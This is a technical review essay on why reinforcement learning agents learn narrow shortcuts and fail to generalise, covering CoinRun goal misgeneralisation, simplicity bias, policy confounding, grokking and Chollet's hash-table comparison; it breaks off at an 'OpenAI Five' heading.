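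These scores fit the shortcut explanation well, but a failed lookup could also produce them, because a frozen opponent creates combinations of ball and paddle positions that the agent rarely or never saw in training. A sharper test would hold the opponent's paddle at several heights while the ball followed the same path. If the position of the agent's paddle changed with the opponent's, the opponent's position would be the cause.

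### The human comparison and a second set of games

The finding that people kept up their scores on many of the altered games comes from 15 games and 128 of the 160 people who completed the study. It is good evidence that practice on the original games can be enough to play the altered ones. It is weaker evidence about what people learned from the original games, since they already knew that balls bounce and that cars are dangerous because they move. An agent that starts from random weights can learn only from the game.

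The paper reports some figures inconsistently. One passage gives the number of participants as 134, and the number of altered games is 30 in one place and 32 in another. These discrepancies are too small to affect the main finding. The paper is a preprint that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues presented at two workshops in 2025, and they had posted no revised version by January 2026.

HackAtari edits the memory of a running game, so an agent could conceivably fail because of a side effect of the editing. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives some evidence against this explanation. The team rewrote the games from scratch and changed the code directly. They trained PPO agents on the unaltered versions of 15 games, using three random seeds, and tested them on altered versions without further training. Scores fell in most cases,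 including on simplified games. In several games, swapping the pictures of objects was enough to lower scores, even though the gameplay stayed the same. The researchers also report that agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten and original versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

Rewriting the games also allows changes that HackAtari could not make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo or turning bonuses into penalties. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that some of these changes are not fair tests of generalisation because they alter the objective or the best strategy. An agent that keeps collecting bonuses after they have become penalties has had no chance to learn that the rules have changed.

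### The agent that runs past the coin

The falling scores in Pong show that something went wrong, but not what the agents were doing. The agents' behaviour in CoinRun suggests a particular rule, which is to run to the end of the level. In training, Langosco and colleagues' agents earned a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the coin was moved, they still dodged obstacles but generally ran past it to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

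Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition applies when the reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where τ is the path the agent takes. The left side is high when the path looks like a sensible route to some goal, and the right side is high when it looks like the output of an arbitrary policy with no goal.

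They checked the definition on example paths in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The measure therefore distinguishes a shortcut from a memorised route, at least in a world small enough for the calculation. It quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers instead counted how often agents missed the coin and reached the end.

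This behaviour could come from a rule of running to the right or a rule of heading for the wall at the end of every level. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The agent's value estimates were highest when it stood just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The agent had therefore learned one wrong rule for choosing actions and a different wrong rule for judging situations, even though its value estimates help train how it chooses actions.

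In another game, the proxy was collecting keys. Agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

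### How much randomisation it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test levels, and larger shares, up to 20%, helped further.

In the five-by-five grid, if the generator moved the coin in 2% of levels, the edge rule would still average at least 0.98 in training, against 1.00 for the coin rule. A difference that small would be easy to overlook in a table of scores. But over 100,000 episodes the agent would meet about 2,000 moved coins, and on these the coin rule earns reward while the edge rule usually earns none. The quick improvement suggests that the CoinRun networks could learn to go to the coin without much trouble, but that training had given them no extra reward for doing so.

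An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so for comparison the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin less often than this. Seeing the coin must have influenced them somewhat, so it is an exaggeration to say that they ignored it.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, and made the region larger in successive experiments. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

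The results probably differ from CoinRun's because of how far the object moves. When the coin can be anywhere in the level, it can be a long way from the end, so running to the right often earns nothing. When the cheese is always near the corner, heading for the corner still works well, even if the agent has to correct its last few steps. Moving the goal a long way in a few levels may therefore discourage the shortcut more than moving it slightly in all of them, although no single experiment here compares the two directly.

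### When the random seed decides

In some training sets, two rules work equally well, and chance decides which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently choosing by colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the original set-up was flawed, because shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and simplified the maze, but most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

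When the line was green, many out of 100 agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still went to the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. All of them had learned to reach the yellow line, and most moved through the mazes as competently as before.

The agent receives the picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so during training an agent could detect the yellow line through either channel. An agent that relied on the red channel could not detect a pure green line on a black background. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

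Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by comparing each agent's choice between a green and a red line with its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Some agents were also complete outliers. Of 512 that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze skilfully. A description of what one agent learned may therefore not apply to an agent from another training run.

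### Whether a shortcut is a mistake

One could object that the edge rule was not a mistake, since it earned every reward in training and no training level distinguished it from the coin rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede a similar point about the stars and moons, where nothing in the training pictures could show a network that shape mattered and location did not. Langosco and colleagues likewise describe their CoinRun and maze tasks as underspecified, and think a learner is bound to fail at them unless its built-in tendencies happen to match what the designer wanted. The seed experiments also support the objection, since a well-posed problem would not have had so many equally successful answers.

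The objection holds for the gem and the red line. Neither object gave any reward in training, so the reward function doesn't rank one above the other, and only the designer's unstated intention could make one of them correct.

The coin is a less clear case. Its reward is 10 wherever it lies, so the reward function correctly specifies what the agent should do even in the changed level. But the agent learned only from the rewards it received, and those were consistent with both rules. The agent can fairly be said to fail at the task, but not to have overlooked evidence.

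When the cheese could lie anywhere in a region near the corner of the maze, going to the corner no longer worked every time, and a policy that looked for the cheese would have earned more reward. The agents still relied on location. A shortcut can therefore survive even when training counts against it, provided it loses little reward. This means that an ambiguous training set cannot be the whole explanation, and that how gradient descent arrives at one rule rather than another must also play a part.

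If the intended rule and a shortcut both fit every level the generator produces, drawing more levels from it will not help. The designer has to add levels in which the two rules lead to different actions, or choose a network that cannot express the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using location to tell the stars from the moons.

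## Why narrow solutions are the easiest to fit

Some of the maze agents kept heading for the corner even though looking for the cheese would have earned them more reward. One explanation is that gradient descent settles on narrow policies because they are the easiest to fit. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

- The training objective scores a policy only on the training levels.
- Several policies score equally well there.
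- Gradient descent reaches some of these policies sooner than others.
- The policies it reaches first are usually narrow.
- Once reward is high, little gradient remains to replace them.

The premises about scoring follow almost directly from how researchers set up training. The premises about gradient descent are empirical, and the evidence for them is mixed.

### What the objective leaves open

A policy-gradient update uses the returns from training episodes and no information about other levels. Researchers do, however, often add a term that has nothing to do with reward. One such term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a network that classifies examples, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimises as

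loss = prediction error + (α / 2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the network's weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't involve unseen levels either, but it can break a tie. If two policies earn the same reward and one of them needs larger weights, training with weight decay favours the other.

Exact ties are also easily broken, since the edge rule scores slightly lower than the coin rule once the coin moves in a few training levels. We therefore have to explain why narrow policies persist despite a slightly lower score.

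### Simple features come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit simple predictive features before complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on classification tasks, not on agents. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

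One of Shah and colleagues' datasets described each example by 50 numbers. The first was a simple, single-piece feature, the other 49 were five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others at once made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the five-band features, so they had been able to learn them all along.

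The result also held for images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on them. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when they were its only input.

A small calculation suggests why networks learn the simple feature first. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The simple feature equals y. A three-band feature is 0 for every negative example, and −1 or +1 equally often for the positive ones. Early in training, the update to a feature's weights is roughly proportional to the average of feature × label. This average is 1 for the simple feature. It is 0 for the three-band feature, because the negative examples contribute nothing and the positive ones cancel out. The weights on the simple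 feature therefore grow at once and soon classify every example correctly. This removes the error that might have changed the other weights. Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, showing that the weights on the three-band feature end training close to their random starting values.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data, in which features are easy to define. They give a general definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several other studies in which networks learned simple functions before complex ones.

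The bias can persist even when the simple feature is less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples, while each complex feature could still classify all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, but they scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples. The simple feature can't account for the difference, and the networks ignored the complex ones, so they must have memorised some of the training examples that it misclassified.

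This is good evidence that gradient descent reaches some solutions sooner than others. It is weaker evidence that the solutions it reaches first are narrow, because a simple feature is narrow only if it stops predicting the label somewhere else. If the coin were the only bright object on the screen, heading for it might be the simplest rule. Simplicity bias also explains shortcuts such as the edge rule better than it explains memorised levels, because a table with a separate entry for every picture in a thousand levels is not simple.

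### From simple policies to complex ones

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) looks for the same order in a reinforcement learning agent. It describes each stage of training with two numbers, the policy's regret and its local learning coefficient.

Regret is the return that a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy:

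regret(π) = best possible average return − average return of π

An agent that averages 0.60 where the best policy averages 0.90 has a regret of 0.30.

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep the regret from changing. λ is low, and the solution counts as simple, when most small random changes to the weights leave the agent's performance intact, and it is high when most of them spoil it. More exactly, the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Halving ε halves the volume when λ is 1, but divides it by about a thousand when λ is 10.

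The agent is a mouse in an open grid of 11 × 11 squares, and it earns a reward for reaching a cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random square in the rest. Training went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese were. Then it took a direct route to the corner, passing through the cheese if a direct route could include it. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret dropped sharply between stages and λ rose, averaging 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages across 25 networks. The estimates varied between networks, with standard deviations of 47 in the second stage and 85 in the third, but the increase from stage to stage is clear.

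A narrow policy can stall training even when it performs much worse than the best policy. The second-stage policy reaches the cheese in about 57% of episodes, yet training stayed with it for a long time. It always finds a cheese in the corner, but when the cheese is at a random square, it succeeds only if the cheese is no lower and no further right than the mouse, which is true of 29% of placements.

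Agents do not always pass through the narrow stages, though. Elliott and colleagues say that when the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, an agent has no reason to favour the corner and does not learn these policies. Whether an early policy is narrow therefore depends on the training levels as well as on gradient descent. Even with the corner over-represented, some agents went directly from the first stage to the last, mostly when the discount factor was close to 1.

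They derive the expected order from a theory of an idealised learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and updates it after each episode. After n episodes this learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

With few episodes, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the regret term outweighs the other, and the learner switches to the more complex policy when

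n / log n = difference in λ ÷ difference in regret

If the policies differ in regret by 0.1, the averages for the last two stages (126 and 329) imply a switch after about 20,000 episodes. If they differ by 0.01, the switch comes after about 250,000. On this account, a shortcut that loses little reward should persist for a long time, as it did in the maze agents.

These episode counts are only an illustration, because real training does not work like the idealised learner. Elliott and colleagues state that the exact relation between real training and the idealised learner is an open problem. Their experiments, which used a basic policy-gradient method in one small gridworld, support the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising λ.

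### Whether high reward ends the learning

Suppose an agent following the edge rule collects the coin in every training episode. If its updates subtract the return predicted by a value function from the return the agent received, and the prediction is accurate, the difference is zero for every action. The updates then don't move the policy towards the coin rule or away from the edge rule.

If the coin moves in 2% of levels, the edge rule earns nothing in most episodes on those levels. With plain returns, a failed episode produces no update, because the update is multiplied by a return of zero. Subtracting the predicted return discourages the actions that led to failure, but it does not reveal which action would have been right. The agent still has to reach the displaced coin by accident before it can learn to go there, so the signal from these levels is weak and depends on how much the agent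 explores.

A high training score slows the replacement of a narrow solution but does not rule it out, because even a weak signal can be enough to replace it. The mouse eventually abandoned both of its early policies, and Elliott and colleagues note that stopping their main run at about checkpoint 2,000 would have left an agent that preferred the corner. Supervised learning has a well-known pattern called grokking, in which a network fits all its training examples but does badly on new ones, then learns to classify the new ones perfectly after much more training.

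### How an agent narrows its own data

Reinforcement learning also favours narrow solutions because the agent's policy generates its training data. An agent that always behaves the same way creates correlations between its observations and rewards that hold only while it keeps behaving that way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then walks to the far end, where the goal of the matching colour gives a reward of +1 and the other gives −1. Each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its own location and can remember earlier observations. Two routes are equally short, and a trained agent can take the upper one after green and the lower one after purple.

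Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes the matching route with probability q. Early in training q is about 0.5, so the agent can't infer the signal from its route and has to remember it. When q has risen to 0.99, an agent on the upper route has seen green 99% of the time. If it forgot the signal and chose the goal from its own location alone, it would lose an average of only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in reward, and nothing once q reaches 1.

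To test for this habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still find the right goal, but an agent that relies on its location goes to the wrong goal. All the places and moves involved are possible in the original maze, so this is a failure within a single level.

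The researchers trained agents with PPO and tested them on the ice throughout training. Scores on the ice rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their two routes. Agents in two other gridworlds showed the same pattern. These agents learned the narrow habit late, after behaving more generally, which contradicts the premise that narrow policies come first. They could not have learned the habit first, because the correlation it relied on did not exist until they had learned to take the matching route.

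DQN did well with and without ice. It learns from a store of past experience, called a replay buffer, so its training data came from many earlier versions of its policy. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, it kept its score on the ice, but with 10,000 its score declined. Random actions also helped PPO, which kept its score on the ice when they replaced 20% of its choices, but they were not enough in one of the other gridworlds.

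*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, traces part of the problem to a detail of the update rule. It compares updates based on plain returns with updates based on advantages, where an advantage is an action's expected return minus the average return expected at that point. The example is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. Opening the door earns a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The agent can see whether it has the key, but in training it nearly always has it by the time it reaches the square next to the door.

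Suppose the agent's value estimate depends only on its location. The figures below are for moving towards the door from that last square.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key | Return with key | Return without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If updates are weighted by plain returns, every success reinforces the move and the rare failure leaves it unchanged, so the network can learn to ignore the key. Weighting them by advantages means that familiar successes soon have almost no effect, while a failure without the key produces a large update against the move.

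In all three gridworlds, agents trained on advantages coped well when forced off their usual routes, and agents trained on plain returns did not. Suau explains that PPO failed earlier, despite using advantages by default, because most versions also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the effect. Switching the rescaling on again brought the failure back. Bigger batches also helped the agents trained on plain returns in two of the gridworlds, but made little difference in the icy maze.

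Both papers use gridworlds that the researchers designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The agents that used the scoreboard to learn Sonic's levels may be an example of the same problem in a more complex environment, since the scoreboard's clock matches an agent's position only if the agent always moves in the same way.

### Value estimates that depend on the level

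Many agents use one network both to choose actions and to predict returns. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that predicting returns can force such a network to recognise individual levels.

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" compares two levels of Ninja, one of the Procgen games. Their opening screens differ only in colour, and the best move in both is to go right. But a PPO agent finished one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the opening screen is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. Nothing in the visible part of the level explains the difference. To predict both values correctly, the network has to identify the level by something irrelevant, such as its black or blue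 background.

If the policy shares the network's internal features, it can now use these level-specific details. They don't help it in a new level, and it may have come to depend on them.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones, but their value estimates were less accurate. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since the number of levels could cause both changes independently. In one Ninja level, the values predicted by the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as it approached the end, as they would if they depended on the number of steps left, while those predicted by the agent trained on 10,000 levels did not.

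Separating the two tasks is a more direct test. Giving the policy its own network does not work well by itself, because rewards alone provide too little information for it to learn useful features from the screen. Raileanu and Fergus therefore also trained the policy network to predict advantages, and used a second network to estimate values. Advantages depend less on how many steps remain than values do, since they only compare one action with the agent's usual behaviour.

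They scaled all scores so that ordinary PPO gets 100 on both training and new levels. Their method scored 131 on training levels and 162 on new ones. The strongest rival, PPG, scored higher on training levels, with 145, but lower on new ones, with 152. In four of the games, they also tested two partial versions of their method, one that kept a shared network and one in which the policy network predicted values instead of advantages. Both did worse on new levels than the full method, so neither the second network nor the new prediction task alone accounts for the improvement.

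The separate value network still seemed to encode how much of each training level remained, but this no longer harmed the policy. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps. They expect their approach to work best in games like Ninja, where the agent sees only part of the level and episodes vary in length.

### When storing levels costs more than solving them

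Narrow solutions can take more bits to store than a general one when there are many training environments. Suppose an agent stores the route through each maze as a list of 20 moves. Choosing among four directions takes 2 bits, so each route takes 40 bits. Suppose also that a general maze solver takes 100,000 bits. Ten routes take only 400 bits, but 2,500 routes take as many bits as the solver, and 10,000 take four times as many. The agent must also tell the mazes apart, which takes at least another 11 bits or so per maze, so the stored routes match the solver's size at about 2,000 mazes instead.

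The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Memorisation takes more storage with every new level, while a general solution stays the same size. A learner that selected the shortest description would therefore memorise the mazes if there were only a few, and learn a general way to solve them if there were many.

However, gradient descent does not search for the shortest description. A pattern of 1,001 alternating bands takes one line to describe, but by Shah and colleagues' measure it needs a boundary of 1,000 pieces. They note that gradient-based methods fail on such patterns when there are many bands. A long table can be much easier to learn, because training can improve each entry separately. The storage calculation therefore shows which solution is shorter, but length affects which one the agent learns only if something in the training process favours shorter solutions.

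In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can shift a network from memorising its training examples to applying a general rule. They suppose that the network can contain a separate circuit, or internal mechanism for producing answers, for each. A circuit is efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights. The memorising circuit forms quickly and brings the training error close to zero, while the general circuit forms more slowly. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss further by strengthening it and letting the memorising circuit fade, and the score on new examples rises.

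Adding training examples makes the memorising circuit less efficient, since it has more to store, but does not affect the general one. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. To measure memorising alone, they trained networks on random answers. As the dataset grew, those networks needed larger weights to stay equally confident, while networks that had learned the rule did not. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random seed, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

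The researchers also predicted from their theory that a network could lose a general rule it had already learned. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until every answer was right, then continued with only a small part of the data. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on the sums left out fell sharply to almost zero. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved this threshold, as they had predicted. They also expected that the two circuits might share control near the threshold. At least six of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums clearly ended with middling accuracy on new sums, such as 83%.

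This loss of a general rule resembles what happened to the PPO agents in the icy maze, which behaved more generally until their own data became too uniform. The causes may differ, since Varma and colleagues attribute the loss they studied to weight decay, while Suau and colleagues attribute theirs to a correlation that the agent created.

Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, which they consider its biggest limitation. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and they suspect that gradient descent itself has some similar effect. They also expect a more gradual transition in realistic tasks, where networks can combine many partial solutions. The maze agents described earlier improved over a wide range of training-set sizes, though the four sizes tested are too few to locate a threshold.

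In modular addition, the general solution was the more efficient one when data were plentiful, whereas in the cheese-seeking mouse's gridworld it was the most complex of the three solutions. These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of narrow solution. Varma and colleagues compared a general rule with memorisation, which becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Elliott and colleagues compared a general rule with a shortcut, "go up and left", which is equally complex however many levels there are. The two theories also use different measures of data. The grokking threshold is a number of distinct examples, whereas n in the gridworld theory is the number of episodes, which keeps growing even if the agent replays the same ten levels.

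Adding levels can therefore make memorising take more bits than learning a rule, but it increases the bits needed for a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of those levels. An agent that keeps the shortcut must then store each failure as an exception. If the coin moves in 2% of 100,000 levels, the agent must store about 2,000 exceptions, which would take 80,000 bits at 40 bits each. A rule that looks for the coin needs no exceptions. Even so, the networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the noisy feature fitted their exceptions one by one and never learned the features that would have made those exceptions unnecessary.

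## Locality-sensitive hashing and the comparison with neural networks

A network that has fitted thousands of training cases one by one still has to act when a new case matches none of them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) likened this to a lookup in a locality-sensitive hash table.

### Hash tables, ordinary and locality-sensitive

A hash table stores items in numbered buckets so that a program can find one without searching through them all. A hash function computes the bucket number from the item itself. Suppose the items are numbers and the function keeps the last two digits. Then 52,317 goes into bucket 17, and a program that later looks for it computes 17 again and opens that bucket. The next number, 52,318, goes into bucket 18, while the distant 80,017 shares bucket 17. This doesn't matter if every query exactly matches a stored item. The 19-entry table in the five-by-five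 grid also requires exact matches.

A locality-sensitive hash function sends similar items to the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, defines such a scheme by the equation

P[h(x) = h(y)] = sim(x, y)

where h is a randomly chosen hash function and sim(x, y) is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

One of his schemes works on vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. It draws a random vector r, multiplies r and the item's vector entry by entry, and adds up the products. The output bit is 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. For example, with r = (1, −2), the items (3, 1) and (2, 2) have totals of 1 and −2, so they get different bits. With r = (2, 1), the totals are 7 and 6, so both get a 1.

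Geometrically, each r defines a flat boundary through the origin, or hyperplane, and the bit records which side of it the vector lies on. Two vectors get different bits only if the boundary passes between them. Since every direction is equally likely, this happens for θ out of every 180 degrees, where θ is the angle between the vectors. Therefore

P(same bit) = 1 − θ/π

with θ in radians, so that π stands for 180 degrees. The vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) are about 27 degrees apart and agree on about 85% of random bits.

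A single bit gives only two buckets. Joining 16 bits into one code gives 65,536, and two vectors share a bucket only if they agree on all 16 bits. Longer codes keep unrelated items apart, but they also separate many similar ones. *Near-Optimal Hashing Algorithms for Approximate Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensions* (Andoni and Indyk, 2008) explains the usual remedy, which is to build several tables with different random functions. The program looks in the query's bucket in every table and compares the query directly with the items it finds there. If p is the chance that the query and a stored item agree on one bit, the chance that they share a bucket in at least one of L tables with k-bit codes is 1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

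| Angle between the vectors | Same bit | Same 16-bit code | Same code in at least one of ten tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 45° | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.000015 | 0.00015 |

### A lookup policy in the grid

Each square of the grid can be represented by three numbers, each 1 or 0, that record whether it holds the agent, a wall or the coin. A picture of the whole grid is then a vector of 75 numbers, seven of which are ones. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is the number of ones they have in the same positions divided by seven, so moving one object produces an angle of 31 degrees.

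Suppose a policy stores the 19 pictures from the single training level, each with its best move. In a new level, it finds the most similar stored picture and copies the move. If it has enough hash tables to find that picture every time, and the agent starts where it did in training, the best match is always the stored picture with the agent on the same square. The agent therefore follows its old route and succeeds if no wall blocks it.

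| Change to the training level | Angle to the best match | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| One wall moved | 31° | 70% |
| Two walls moved | 44° | 48% |
| Three walls moved | 55° | 30% |
| Four walls moved | 65° | 17% |
| Five walls moved | 73° | 8% |
| Coin moved to the second column | 31° | 25% |

The policy gets steadily worse as the walls become less familiar. Moving the coin changes the picture no more than moving one wall, but it harms performance more because it changes the best move from most squares. Lookup works only if similar pictures have similar best moves. *DiffClone* (2024) identifies the same assumption in a robot-control method that averages the actions from the most similar stored demonstrations.

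More data would fix the problem with walls. The generator's 2,904 layouts have 19 pictures each, so a table of 55,176 entries would cover everything the agent could see in training and solve every level the generator can produce. But if the coin moved, the best match would still be the picture with the same walls and the coin in its old place, so the agent would still go to the old place.

### Chollet's argument

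Chollet grades systems by how new a situation they can handle:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position does not generalise at all, because nothing it meets is uncertain.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, given dense examples of it. An image classifier that tells new pictures of cats from new pictures of dogs has this ability.
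- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not foresee. One example is a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen.
- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet counted humans and possibly other intelligent species as the only examples.

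By this standard, a test on unseen CoinRun levels measures only local generalisation, because the new levels come from a known generator.

His argument about game-playing agents starts from a table with a locality-sensitive hash function. Such a table generalises only to inputs similar to those it has stored. The hash function determines how similar they must be, and this doesn't change as the table stores more data. Similarly, 55,176 stored pictures did not help when the coin was moved.

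Even a table this limited can "solve" any task for which the designer can generate unlimited training data, and Chollet gives video games as an example. The designer only has to sample the possible situations densely and attach a suitable action to each. Chollet claims that the deep learning models of the time were also local-generalisation systems, "conceptually similar to a locality-sensitive hashtable". He concludes that beating people at a game is no evidence of general ability, because a designer can achieve that much skill by using enough data.

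The conclusion holds even if the claim about networks is wrong, because a score that a table could reach doesn't by itself show that an agent is doing anything more. But a table would need dense data to reach that score, so an agent that reaches it after seeing far fewer situations must be generalising further than the table does. Chollet therefore wants researchers to consider a system's training data and built-in knowledge when they judge its skill.

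The claim about networks has weaker support. Chollet cites five works for it, including his own textbook and Justesen and colleagues' study of single-level training, which could not establish whether agents had learned a table, a script or a crude rule. Chollet also allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalise more strongly. Researchers would have to show this by measuring how much data and prior knowledge a system needs and how new its tasks are, because beating human players after unlimited training would not be enough.

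### When the measure of similarity is learned

Charikar's hyperplanes are random and fixed, whereas training changes which situations a network treats as similar. More data could therefore help a network generalise in a way that it cannot help a table with a fixed hash function. If a network learned to represent the grid by the route from the agent to the coin, a level with a moved coin might closely match one it had stored. The comparison allows for this, because Chollet argues that how broadly a table generalises depends on how abstract its hash function is. But a table with a good enough hash function could generalise broadly, so likening a network to a table explains little until we know which features of the input the network's hash function depends on.

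Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, found that the choice of hash function matters a great deal. They used Charikar's hyperplanes to count how often an agent had visited similar Atari screens, and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. The hash codes determined only this bonus, and a neural network chose the actions. In Frostbite, agents averaged 3,326 points with 16-bit codes, 4,683 with 256-bit codes and 1,117 with 512-bit codes. The longest codes changed with trivial details, so every screen counted as new.

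Tang and colleagues designed a hash code by hand for Montezuma's Revenge, using facts such as the agent's position and room number. Adding the positions of enemies in the first two rooms reduced the average score from 5,661 to 1,672, because the agent earned bonuses for watching enemies move instead of entering other rooms. They conclude that a good hash function should group situations by their relevance to the task, not only by how they look.

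Some agents choose actions by lookup. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) describes one for Atari that stores the highest return that ever followed each action in each situation. In a new situation, it averages the values from the 11 nearest stored situations. One version measures nearness after compressing the screen to 64 numbers by random projection. In all five games tested, the agent initially learned faster than DQN and the other deep networks, but some of the networks later overtook it in Q\*bert and River Raid.

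Blundell and colleagues attribute this to the networks' "non-local generalisation capabilities", but they did not test the explanation. If correct, it would count against Chollet's comparison. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also says that table-based agents do not generalise well.

Lookup can compete with trained networks when a network supplies the measure of similarity. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent that searches 100 recordings of human play for the moment most similar to its current situation, then copies the player's actions. It searches again when its situation no longer resembles the recorded one. It judges similarity with a network pretrained on more than 70,000 hours of video. The agent found a cave in 40% of its runs, while three networks of the same family, fine-tuned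 on the same recordings, found one in 15%, 25% and 30%. The agent learned by imitation, not reinforcement, and it is unknown how much the pretrained network contributed to its success.

### OpenAI Five

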